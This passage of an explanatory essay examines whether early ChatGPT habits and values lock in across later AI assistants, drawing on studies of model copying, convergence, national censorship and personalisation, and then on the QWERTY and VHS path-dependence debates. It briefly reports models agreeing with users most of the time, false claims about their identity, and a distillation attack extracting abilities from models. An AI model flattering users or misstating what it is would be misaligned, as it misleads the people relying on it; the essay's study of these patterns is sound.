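Krishna and Jain call their results correlative. Another AI model made all the judgments, and it was inconsistent in classifying some false claims as direct or indirect. The stories may also have encouraged some models to role-play.

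The falls for Qwen and Kimi show that this habit can almost disappear from one version to the next, but the developers may still have been copying. A developer could delete every mention of OpenAI or Anthropic from the copied answers and keep their hedges, refusals and reassuring openings, which an identity test would not detect.

Copying continued. Krishna and Jain cite a 2026 Anthropic report about a large-scale "distillation attack", an attempt to extract abilities from AI models in order to train competing ones. The copiers want those abilities, and any values their models pick up are probably incidental. It may also matter that the report came from Anthropic, since OpenAI's models were the obvious ones to copy in early 2023, but by 2026 copiers could also choose other companies' models.

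### Copying, or the same pressures twice?

Two assistants can be alike even if neither learned from the other. If raters everywhere like long answers, as OpenAI's trainers did, every company that trains on ratings will tend to get a wordy model. The same agencies may supply raters to several companies, and researchers take their ideas to new jobs, as Askell did. Any of these could explain a shared preference for reassurance.

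Useless traits are better evidence of copying than useful ones. Reassurance pleases users, so two companies might develop it independently. But a company gains nothing when its assistant says that a rival built it. Alpaca's short answers are similar evidence, because a group choosing freely would have been unlikely to settle on the typical length of text-davinci-003's answers.

HC3 would allow a more systematic test. It holds early ChatGPT's and people's answers to about 24,000 questions. Researchers could put the same questions to the models of 2026 and look for features that are common in ChatGPT's answers, rare in people's, and of no obvious use. They would also need a few assistants trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release and on the judgments of newly hired raters. Any of these features that those assistants shared with ChatGPT would be due to common pressures, and the rest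 of what the 2026 models shared with ChatGPT would be a fair estimate of copying.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure any imprint. Some of its examples show how readily a developer can depart from an existing default, even when ChatGPT is famous and has many imitators. Elon Musk presented xAI's Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot in 2023, and some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, consistent with China's content rules.

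### What is left of the habits of 2022

Models seem to remind users much less often that they are talking to a language model, though this impression isn't based on a count. The reminder helped no one, and OpenAI had wanted to remove it from the start. At least two families of models also make far fewer false claims about their identity than they used to.

Agreeableness has lasted better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users most of the time in Naveed and Fain's test. We have no result for the 2022 ChatGPT on the same test, so we can't say whether its successors have become more or less agreeable. We also don't know whether GPT-5.4-mini inherited the habit or learned it again from newer ratings.

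A habit passed on only by copying would tend to fade. Suppose ChatGPT opened with reassurance 20 percentage points more often than a model trained on other sources would. If half of each new generation's training examples come from the previous generation and half from sources unaffected by ChatGPT, the difference falls to 10 points in the first generation of copies and to 0.6 points in the fifth. If nine tenths come from the previous generation, about 12 points remain in the fifth. A heavily copied habit could therefore last for years, but something would have to reinforce it for the difference to last indefinitely.

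ChatGPT's popularity reinforced the spread of its habits for a while, because users kept posting its answers where other developers could collect them. But any popular model has this advantage, so once developers have a better model to learn from, that model's habits spread in the same way. A developer can also drop a catchphrase without anyone else dropping it, whereas a driver can't safely switch sides of the road alone. Other models inherited both the catchphrase and the false names, but both have proved easy to remove, so neither looks like lock-in.

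Reassurance is harder to classify. It might have persisted because early users got used to it and then rewarded it in later models, which would be path dependence. It might equally have persisted because each new group of raters likes it independently of earlier models. In Mori and Hisakado's model, this second explanation corresponds to an independent pull, h, towards reassurance. If it is right, hiring a different 40 contractors in 2022 would have made little difference to the assistants of 2026.

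## Would everyone end with the same values, or different groups with different ones?

If raters everywhere independently like reassurance, assistants from different companies and countries should all end up reassuring. But if raters' preferences depend more on what is already popular around them, one group could settle on reassurance and another on frankness, with each group's members and the models trained on them reinforcing its preference. Whether a loop with two attractors leads every group to the same one depends largely on how much the groups influence each other.

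### Two groups that influence each other

With J = 1.5 and h = 0, a single group in the tanh model ends up about 7% or 93% frank. Suppose instead that there are two groups of equal size, with frank shares z₁ and z₂, and that a fraction c of each group's influence comes from the other group. The chance that the next piece of feedback in the first group is frank is then

q₁ = (1 + tanh[J((1 − c)(2z₁ − 1) + c(2z₂ − 1))])/2,

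and the second group's formula is the same with z₁ and z₂ swapped. This is only an illustration, with values of J and c chosen to show what can happen.

At c = 0.1, the groups can hold opposite profiles indefinitely, one about 83% frank and the other about 17%. Each is less extreme than it would be alone, because the other group pulls it towards the middle. If both shares rise or fall slightly together, they return to where they were. Either group can be the frank one, and the groups can also agree, both at 93% or both at 7%, so there are four attractors.

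At c = 0.15, there is still an equilibrium with the groups on opposite sides, at about 69% and 31%, but it is unstable. The tanh curve is steeper near the middle, so at these shares a one-point rise in both groups produces a further rise of about 1.3 points in both, compared with 0.85 at c = 0.1. Both groups therefore drift to the same side. If they start at 90% and 20%, both end up at 93%, because the first group started further from an even split.

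The change happens at about c = 0.12. Groups can stay apart despite more contact when reinforcement is stronger. The limit is 21% contact when J = 2.2 and 3% when J = 1.1.

A single model used by everyone adds to c even if the two groups never talk to each other. Suppose the model learns equally from both groups, reproduces their average exactly, and supplies a fraction s of the influence on each person, with the rest coming from that person's own group. Half of the model's influence on each group then comes from the other group, so c = s/2. The groups can stay on opposite sides only while the model supplies less than about 24% of the influence.

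A small group has less protection. If it makes up 10% of the population and the model learns from each group in proportion to its size, the limit falls to about 11%, because 90% of what the model passes on to the small group comes from the large one.

Having several competing models would do less to keep groups' values different if the models all learned from the same web pages and from each other's answers. It could do more if each group used its own model and each developer trained mainly on its own users. National models might come closer to this, especially where people write in a language that few outsiders read. In an experiment by Kovač and colleagues, text from one source rarely affected what happened to text from another, which suggests that even a single model could keep influences from different sources partly separate.

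Groups may also differ because they have their own reasons to. Suppose J is 0.8, which is too low for either group alone to have two attractors. Suppose also that one group has an independent pull of h = 0.3 towards frankness and the other an equal pull towards reassurance. At c = 0.15, they settle at about 77% and 23% from any starting point. A lasting difference between two countries therefore doesn't show that either could have turned out like the other.

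### How alike are the models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that models are converging. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as one for a motto for a social media page, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They used another model to convert every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction.

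Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of the same iPhone cases shared several phrases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers in different regions may share sources of data, or that model-written text may have got into the training sets. They could not check either explanation, because companies keep the details of training private. It is also possible that raters share similar tastes, or that some models directly copy others, as early imitations of ChatGPT did.

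*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores overstate the convergence. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, so they score well above two unrelated answers even if their ideas have nothing in common. The paper examines pairs of answers that addressed the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

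It is also unclear whether people would be more varied. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and a model that uses it in most of its answers may be reproducing human habits rather than narrowing them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that an AI model had written most of those they received. (If they were right, the baseline for measuring this effect is itself becoming hard to find.)

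In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to values than a choice of metaphor. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value, such as security, tradition or concern for others. Five American and five Chinese models answered. The researchers recorded how often each model chose each of ten values, then calculated how strongly these frequencies correlated between models. Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00, including pairs of one American and one Chinese model.

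Among 47 people in the United States, by contrast, correlations between individuals ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this spread must be noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions, while each model answered thousands. GPT-4o and a Qwen model had also written all the options, which may have made the choices clearer to models than to people. Still, the average profile of the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with that of the models. If this holds more widely, a model can match the average person closely but differ from many of its users.

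A much larger study of people, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), found that models' values were to one side of the average person's. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between model-written answers to everyday requests. The researchers hand-picked most of these answers to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, people's preferences varied widely around a balanced middle. The English answers of all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards more traditional answers.

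Ratings may sustain this sameness. Developers usually ask people to choose between answers sampled from a model, and in 60% to 80% of cases a set of four contained no answer on the traditional side, or none that put physical and economic security first. A rater who wanted such an answer could not choose one. Criticism could disappear from the data in the same way. If a model opens with criticism only 10% of the time, four independent answers will all open with reassurance 66% of the time, and the developer cannot learn from those sets how many people would have preferred criticism.

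In the same study, simply asking one model for four answers representing diverse values partly solved the problem. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The models could evidently produce the missing answers but did not do so by default, so people who want alternatives have to ask for them. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a request made the answers more varied by their numerical measures, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

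### Where developers and countries differ

Models that respond alike to ordinary requests may differ when two values conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force such conflicts. In one, the user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. A model can comply or warn the user that the claim is unsafe, a choice similar to ours between reassurance and frankness.

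Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Anthropic's Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the number doesn't measure how often users meet these differences. But it does show that models can answer everyday questions almost identically and still have different priorities.

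A model's moral judgements may depend on its size as well as its developer. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' judgements of 116 short moral scenarios with those of a representative sample of Americans, and found that each developer's larger models were further from the human answers than its smaller ones.

The differences between countries are easier to see in politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, and then to rate how favourable their own descriptions were. They ran the tests in up to six languages in late 2024, so the models are now old.

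Western models were relatively favourable to people known for supporting equality, minorities and human rights. Models made for Arabic speakers were less favourable to them, and Chinese models were particularly critical of opponents of the Chinese state. American models also differed among themselves, with Gemini the most progressive. Chinese models for the domestic market differed from those for users abroad.

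The language of the request mattered too. In Buyl and colleagues' data, the differences between languages largely resemble those between the regions where people speak them, so the effects of language and region are hard to separate. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that a single model's moral judgements depend on the language. A company with one model for the whole world could therefore give Russian and English speakers different defaults, and c between them would then be smaller than expected for groups using the same model.

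Some national differences between models come from the law. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time.

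Training data could explain part of this gap, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from Chinese text. But asking the questions in English made less difference than switching to a foreign model, and the gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects. The Chinese model that refused least was released before the rules took effect, but it also came from an academic project, which might explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu call the results suggestive and do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

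In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models political requests that differed only in the place they concerned. Chinese models refused more often when the place was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. They also refused to help with organising people more often than with expressing an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. General caution does not obviously explain these differences.

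Russia shows a pattern similar to China's. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions asked in Russian about political figures. Some refusals occurred only because a model lacked information about the person, so a high refusal rate does not prove censorship.

In the two-group model, a content rule is best represented as a difference in h, because it applies regardless of what the population currently prefers. It can keep two countries' models different even when reinforcement is weak and contact is frequent. It is less certain that the rule also keeps the two populations' values different, since a refusal gives the user no opinion to adopt.

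National rules can also reach other countries when training builds a restriction into a model, because anyone who downloads the model gets the restriction too. A filter on a company's own service affects only that service. Liu, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether filters or training explained their results, but the difference between China and elsewhere also appeared in models that anyone can download.

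Most of these national and commercial differences have identifiable causes in laws, languages, customers or written principles, so they are weak evidence of path dependence. Jedlička lists divergence between political regimes as one mechanism that could make AI's future branch, but this could happen without any accident. The evidence would be stronger if two developers with similar data, raters and rules had models that settled on different values and kept them. The American companies come closest to this, but they have written different principles for their models, and that alone could explain why Claude and Gemini have different priorities.

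### One assistant for each person

A developer can also let an assistant adapt to each user, so that a blunt person, for example, gets a blunt assistant. Qiu and colleagues point out that current models learn mostly from all users together. They argue that personalising a model "merely shrinks" the echo chamber from one shared by everybody to a separate one for each user.

The tanh model illustrates the effect of personalisation when each person and her assistant form a separate group, with J = 1.5, h = 0 and no outside influence. If 55% of a person's feedback is frank at first, the share drifts towards 93%, whereas a starting share of 45% drifts towards 7%. When people start out evenly spread around 50%, the society-wide share of frank feedback stays at 50%, and people end up differing from each other more than before. But nobody is left in the middle, and each person has become harder to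 influence.

Such a split happens only if J exceeds 1 within the pair, and a shared model partly protects against it. If half the population is on each side and more than about 24% of the influence on each person comes from a model trained on the whole population, the split becomes unstable. The drawback is that everyone then ends up on the same side.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that, by their theorem on false beliefs, lock-in can occur with any number of people. However, the condition is much harder to meet with a single user. With 100 users and one model, the product of the two trust weights only has to exceed 0.01. With one user it has to exceed 1, so the user or the assistant must trust the other's beliefs more than their own.

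This may still happen, because a personal assistant can place as much trust in its one user as a shared model might divide among 100 users, which makes the condition the same in both cases. A user may also trust an assistant more once it has learned to sound like her.

A separate chamber for each person would also make individual errors larger, but the errors would differ from person to person. In the earlier example, 100 users and their model become locked in with a typical error 4% as large as that of a single measurement. If one user and a personal assistant double-count evidence at the same rate (with both trust weights at 1.2), their typical error is about 21%, because there are no other users to average over. But 100 such users would be wrong in different directions, so the average of their beliefs would typically be off by only about 2%. They would disagree and might notice it, which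 is less likely among people who share one wrong belief.

This difference matters if the worry is that a whole society will lose its alternatives. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that personalised systems, culturally diverse models, varied prompts and people's distrust of algorithms may all weaken a monoculture of advice. They also argue that how alike people's decisions become depends on how concentrated the providers are and how often people act on the advice. Qiu and colleagues' argument is compatible with this because it is about whether each person can still change her mind, rather than how much people differ from one another.

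Evidence from recommender systems, which have personalised what people see for years, is mixed. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials in which recommenders produced echo chambers, other studies that found the opposite, and reviews that reached no firm conclusion. A chatbot may have a stronger effect, since it can write a new argument to suit each user instead of choosing among things other people have written. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, describes this worry in its title.

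The answer may depend largely on how the assistant adapts to each user. A user who chooses frank feedback from a menu has expressed her own preference, and she can change the setting later. If the assistant instead infers her preference from which answers she liked, the inference will also reflect the effects of its own earlier answers. For example, if it opened with praise in her first few conversations and she got used to that, it could conclude that she had wanted reassurance all along.

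## Was QWERTY a lasting mistake, and what does the dispute teach about lock-in?

Economists have a similar difficulty with technology. People may keep an old product because it suits them, or because they and everyone around them have learned to use it. The most famous example is the standard typewriter keyboard, known as QWERTY after the first six letters of its top row. Economists have argued about it for forty years, and much of the argument is about what should count as a mistake.

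### David's account

The economist Paul David told the story of the QWERTY keyboard in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In 1867 Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter. Its letters were on metal bars that swung up and struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight. If a bar jammed near the printing point, every further keystroke printed the same letter again, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes rearranged his alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and made the last changes, which put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that salesmen could type it quickly.

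QWERTY had only a small lead at first. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors were bringing out typewriters without the type bars that jammed. Some of these had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

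David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed for Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Three conditions then favoured QWERTY. First, the parts of the system were interrelated, because a typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire people trained on its keyboard. Second, there were returns to scale, since each additional QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more valuable, and each additional QWERTY typist made the machines more valuable. Third, training was hard to undo. By the 1890s a manufacturer could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

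David compares typists' choices of keyboard to draws from a generalised Pólya urn. He adds that expectations can magnify a small lead, since people may learn a keyboard simply because they expect it to win.

In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a layout that he claimed was faster, less tiring and easier to learn. David reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system", and that decentralised decisions had kept it there.

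### Who ran the Navy trial

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found almost no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better and called QWERTY "about as good a design as any alternative". They made the same case for general readers in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine.

They had trouble even finding the Navy report. Several national libraries and archives had no copy, but an organisation called Dvorak International had one in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. In the trial, 14 typists trained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours and became 75% faster, while 18 who trained on QWERTY became 28% faster.

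The researchers measured the two groups' gains differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three typists had scored zero at the start. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Without that averaging, the gain would have been a little over 50%, still less than the Dvorak group's 75%. But the report omitted how the Navy had picked the QWERTY typists and how dexterous they were, so we can't attribute the remaining difference to the keyboard.

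Dvorak himself conducted the trial, according to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Dvorak was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. He also owned the patent on the keyboard, and the Carnegie Commission for Education had paid at least $130,000 for his earlier studies.

In the mid-1950s Strong ran a more careful test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Later tests at a company and a university were narrower and had no comparison group.

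| Test | Result on the Dvorak keyboard | Comparison group on QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 75% faster after 83 hours | 28% faster |
| General Services Administration, mid-1950s | Over 100 hours to regain old speed, then slower progress than the comparison group | Matched in skill and given parallel training |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 2.6% above old speed after 104 hours | None |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Up to 97.6% of old speed after 100 hours | None |

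Strong's test had only ten typists in each group, but it is the best of the four. He concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining its typists on Dvorak, and should give them more practice on QWERTY instead. His finding is about experienced typists, and we can't infer much from it about beginners, who have no old habits to unlearn. Dvorak's own studies did include beginners, but they compared pupils at a university's laboratory school with pupils at ordinary high schools, and the differences seemed to shrink as training went on.

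Dvorak's layout may still be slightly better. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who helped David research his 1985 article, notes that Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimates about 10%. Puffert accepts that the cost of switching would outweigh the benefit.

A slightly faster keyboard layout can be worth learning for a beginner but not for an experienced typist. Suppose retraining takes 100 working hours and makes someone 5% faster. A person who types for 1,000 hours a year would then save about 48 hours a year and make up the retraining time in just over two years. Someone who types for 200 hours a year would need more than ten years. But a beginner who has to spend 100 hours learning one layout or the other would benefit immediately, as long as employers had the right machines.

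The size of the advantage also affects one of Liebowitz and Margolis's main arguments. They point out that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would earn at least 2,200% a year on the investment, and no firm with a large typing pool would turn that down. This argument is persuasive against the Navy's claim, but less so if the cost takes two years to recover, because employers have little reason to pay for a skill that a typist can take to another firm, as David noted in 1985.

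### How QWERTY got ahead

Popular histories give much of the credit for QWERTY's success to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a touch typist on a Remington, beat Louis Taub, who hunted for each key on a Caligraph, a machine with a different keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many other contests and demonstrations. McGurrin won one that August at 95.8 words a minute, and another competitor reached 95.2. In early 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph. The speeds are not strictly comparable, since McGurrin was taking dictation and Osborne was giving a demonstration, but QWERTY clearly had serious competition.

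As Puffert points out, this shows that the Cincinnati contest was not decisive, but David's explanation did not require it to be. David had argued that typing schools and manuals first taught touch typing on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that makers of other keyboards could have offered training when they sold machines to new offices. They give evidence that manufacturers helped businesses find typists as late as 1923, but none that manufacturers offered training while QWERTY was becoming dominant. So we still don't know whether QWERTY won because of its layout or because more people had already learned it.

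### Three kinds of lasting choice

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. They illustrate the distinction with two home video recorder formats, Sony's Beta and JVC's VHS. VHS won the market in the 1980s, and people often say that Beta was better.

Suppose the two formats were equally good. People want to exchange tapes and rent films, so one format was likely to take over, and chance might have decided which. The choice would then be lasting but harmless, which Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence. They also give the example of someone who parts their hair on the left for life because of a whim.

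Now suppose Beta turned out to be better, but nobody could have known this until after VHS had won. This is second-degree path dependence, in which people might regret a choice even though it was reasonable given what they knew.

Only third-degree path dependence involves a remediable error, in which people end up with the worse option even though a better one was feasible and somebody knew it or could have known. For example, most buyers might have preferred Beta but bought VHS because they didn't realise that others felt the same. Staying with VHS would also be a remediable error if everyone could gain by switching to Beta now, even after paying all the costs of switching.

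The history doesn't fit any of these stories well. Sony launched Beta in 1975 with one-hour cassettes, and JVC chose a larger cassette that could hold two hours. By the time VHS machines went on sale in the United States in 1977, Beta had had the market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA, which sold the VHS machines, had asked for one that could record a whole football game, and got one that recorded for four hours. VHS was outselling Beta within months, and by mid-1979 it was selling more than twice as many. The magazine *Consumer Reports* compared picture quality four times and preferred VHS twice and Beta once, with one tie.

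An early lead therefore didn't protect Beta from a competitor with a feature people wanted. Puffert, drawing on work by Cusumano and colleagues, adds that increasing returns still played a part. Manufacturers and dealers backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to win, and the market for rented films later drove Beta out. VHS may have got ahead because it recorded for longer, but increasing returns explain why Beta then disappeared instead of keeping a small share of the market.

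### Why coordination counts as a cost

A million households might each be better off if they all changed format together. But someone would have to find out what they wanted, persuade them and organise the change. Liebowitz and Margolis count this work as a real cost, like the cost of making new machines, because leaving it out would mean comparing the actual outcome with one that nobody could bring about.

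Suppose each household would gain $100 from switching formats, after paying for its new machine, for a total of $100 million. Staying with the old format is a remediable error if organising the switch costs $40 million, but not if it costs $120 million. At the higher cost, the outcome is irremediable in this sense even though every household would prefer the other format.

Part of the dispute is about what "lock-in" means. Puffert explains that David and Arthur use the word for a stable outcome that cannot be remedied if it is inefficient. Liebowitz and Margolis criticize only claims that people are stuck with something they could profitably change. A society could therefore be locked in, in David and Arthur's sense, without passing up a profitable change, which is the error Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare.

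They expect such errors to be rare because whoever knows about a better option can often make money from it. Their argument uses an example from Arthur with two technologies, A and B. The first ten adopters of A get 10 points each, the next ten get 11, and so on. B starts at 4 points and rises by 3 with each ten adopters. As in the earlier example of frankness and reassurance, people who take what is worth more at the time all choose A, although B would be worth more in total to 100 adopters, at 1,750 points against 1,450. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which doesn't match Arthur's numbers, but their argument doesn't depend on it.)

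If someone owns B, they can pay the first twenty adopters to choose it. This would take 6 points for each of the first ten and 3 for each of the next ten, or 90 in total. After thirty adoptions, B is worth 13 points, while the undeveloped A is still worth 10. The owner can then charge later adopters for the difference, up to a total of 840 points over the remaining seventy. A's owner could respond with subsidies, but could not afford to spend as much, because A creates less value overall.

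This remedy requires an owner who can foresee B's value. Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies, and Puffert argues that people often can't foresee how a new technology will develop. Dvorak did own a patent on his keyboard and promoted it for decades, so its failure is some evidence that its advantage was small. The remedy is harder to imagine for frankness, which nobody owns.

Coordination costs can also depend on laws that people can change. Britain's railways kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the mid-20th century. Puffert cites estimates by Scott that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at fixed rates or to pay their owners substantial compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons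 were gone. The problem ended only after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries.

Puffert thinks this may have been a remediable error, although Scott did not work out whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the cost. The case shows that even when coordination costs are high, we have to ask whether somebody could have lowered them.

### David's replies

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David responded to several critics. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why, if a better keyboard existed, an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched to it. David considers this test circular because it assumes that a firm will correct any inefficient standard, then treats the absence of a correction as proof that the standard is efficient. But what is profitable for one firm, given what everyone else uses, can differ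 from what would be best for everyone together.

This is a good reply to the argument from survival, but it doesn't answer Strong's test, which measured typing speeds directly. If the Dvorak typists had typed much faster, that would have been evidence against QWERTY no matter how many firms used it.

David also objects that his critics put the burden of proof only on those who doubt that the market chose well. Economic theory gives reasons to expect competition to produce efficient outcomes under certain conditions, but these don't hold when one person's choice makes the same choice more valuable to others. He argues that people who say the market chose the best keyboard must then prove it, while those who doubt it don't have to prove that it chose badly. But this only shifts the burden to the other side. If the usual reasons to expect efficiency don't apply, that isn't evidence of a mistake,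 so without good evidence we shouldn't assume either that QWERTY is efficient or that it isn't.

David also argues that comparing keyboards today misses earlier losses. A layout that makes little difference on a computer might have made more difference on a manual typewriter. He thinks the money people spend working around a poor standard should count too. This is fair in principle, but nobody has added up that spending for QWERTY.

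He also argues that path dependence matters even when no outcome is better than another. Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, complain that David and others now play down market failure while still claiming that their theories matter for policy. The 1985 article gives some grounds for the complaint. Puffert calls its remark about decentralised decisions a minor part of the argument, but David put the remark in his concluding section and opened with the Navy's ten-day figure. Liebowitz and Margolis were entitled to test both. They succeeded against the claim that QWERTY is much worse, but that does not refute the claim that history helped to select it.

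### Two requirements for path dependence

David sets two requirements for a case of path dependence. First, several feasible paths must have existed at some point, each locally stable, so that people who started down different paths would not soon have ended up at the same outcome. Second, the selection among them must have had little to do with the consequences that interest us now. It may have been the unintended result of many separate choices, or one powerful actor may have chosen deliberately but given little weight to those consequences.

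An "accident" in this sense can be a deliberate and sensible choice. Remington's mechanics presumably had good reasons for their changes, but those reasons did not include the comfort of computer users. By the same standard, the instructions that OpenAI deliberately wrote for its raters in 2022 could count as an accident. David says that to show the market also failed, one must show that the source of the increasing returns prevented prices from guiding people to the best outcome.

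In van de Rijt's experiments, the better options always recovered, so the inferior ones were not locally stable. But his participants gained nothing from choosing the same option as others, whereas typists and employers gain from using the same keyboard.

Suppose ten typists each get 1 point for every other person who uses the same layout, plus 3 points for using the better one. If all ten use the worse layout, each gets 9 points, and anyone who switches alone gets 3. Switching raises a typist's score only if at least four others have already switched. The worse layout is therefore locally stable. But if five people switched together, each would score higher by staying with the new layout than by going back alone, and the other five would then gain by switching too.

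Ten people in a laboratory could probably agree to switch standards together if they were allowed to talk, but millions of typists could not. An experiment in which a small group escaped an inferior standard would therefore be weak evidence that a large market would too. It would be more worrying if even a small group stayed stuck when its members could talk.

### Would QWERTY win again?

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, argued in 2013 that QWERTY would always win if history were rerun. Galbraith and Kay (2025) explain the evidence in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Early typewriters were most likely to jam when the typist struck two letters in succession whose bars were next to each other. Kay counted how often this would happen in typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. QWERTY produced 146 such cases, Dvorak's layout produced 2,358,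 and an alphabetical layout produced even more.

QWERTY was therefore a very good design for those machines, and Dvorak's layout would have been a poor one. The count also makes it hard to believe that Sholes arrived at his arrangement by luck. Kay argues similarly in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) that the French, German and Italian variants were each an efficient adaptation to local needs.

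Galbraith and Kay go further and call QWERTY part of a brilliant business strategy, but the evidence for this is weaker. They examined about 600 letters and other documents connected with Sholes and his partner James Densmore, and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They suspect that the partners kept quiet to protect a trade secret. But the partners might have said little because they didn't think the layout was especially important. In a letter of November 1872, Densmore wrote that changing the keyboard made "little or no difference", though he thought it better for all the machines to be alike.

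Arthur commented on Kay's argument in 2013, and Galbraith and Kay cite him for the observation that QWERTY has become part of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. This may help explain why a dispute about typing speeds has lasted so long. People would like QWERTY to be efficient or a mistake depending on whether they trust or distrust markets, but we can't learn how often markets fail from a single keyboard.

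Kay's findings are also compatible with much of David's account. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay had concluded that the evidence supported David and Arthur's view of QWERTY as path dependent. The layout solved a problem that later typewriters did not have, and it stayed in use for more than a century after the problem was gone. That meets David's second requirement, because the reason for choosing the layout had little to do with its later use.

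Whether it meets the first depends on where the rerun begins. If it begins in 1873, with Remington about to produce a machine whose type bars jam, QWERTY may well win nearly every time. If it begins before anyone had settled on that mechanism, a machine like Crandall's, which carried its type on a revolving sleeve, might have become popular first. Its makers would not have needed to keep common letter pairs apart, and touch typing might have developed on a different keyboard. We can't tell from Kay's count how likely that was.

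The conditions that once held QWERTY in place have weakened. A typist in 1900 who preferred another layout needed an employer with the right machine. Today almost anyone can change their computer's keyboard layout in the settings, without waiting for others to switch. Few people have done so, which suggests that for most people who already know QWERTY, the gain from switching is too small to justify the practice it takes. But this doesn't show which layout they would have preferred if they had learned both as beginners.

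## Could a society leave a set of values it had reached through AI?

A typist who wants another keyboard layout can select it in the settings, but then has to relearn how to type. An AI company can change an assistant's default for hundreds of millions of people in a day, without asking them to agree on anything. Organising everyone, which Liebowitz and Margolis counted as an obstacle to leaving a bad standard, therefore takes much less work for AI defaults than for keyboards. But the company can't change its users' habits, or what they have already written, as quickly.

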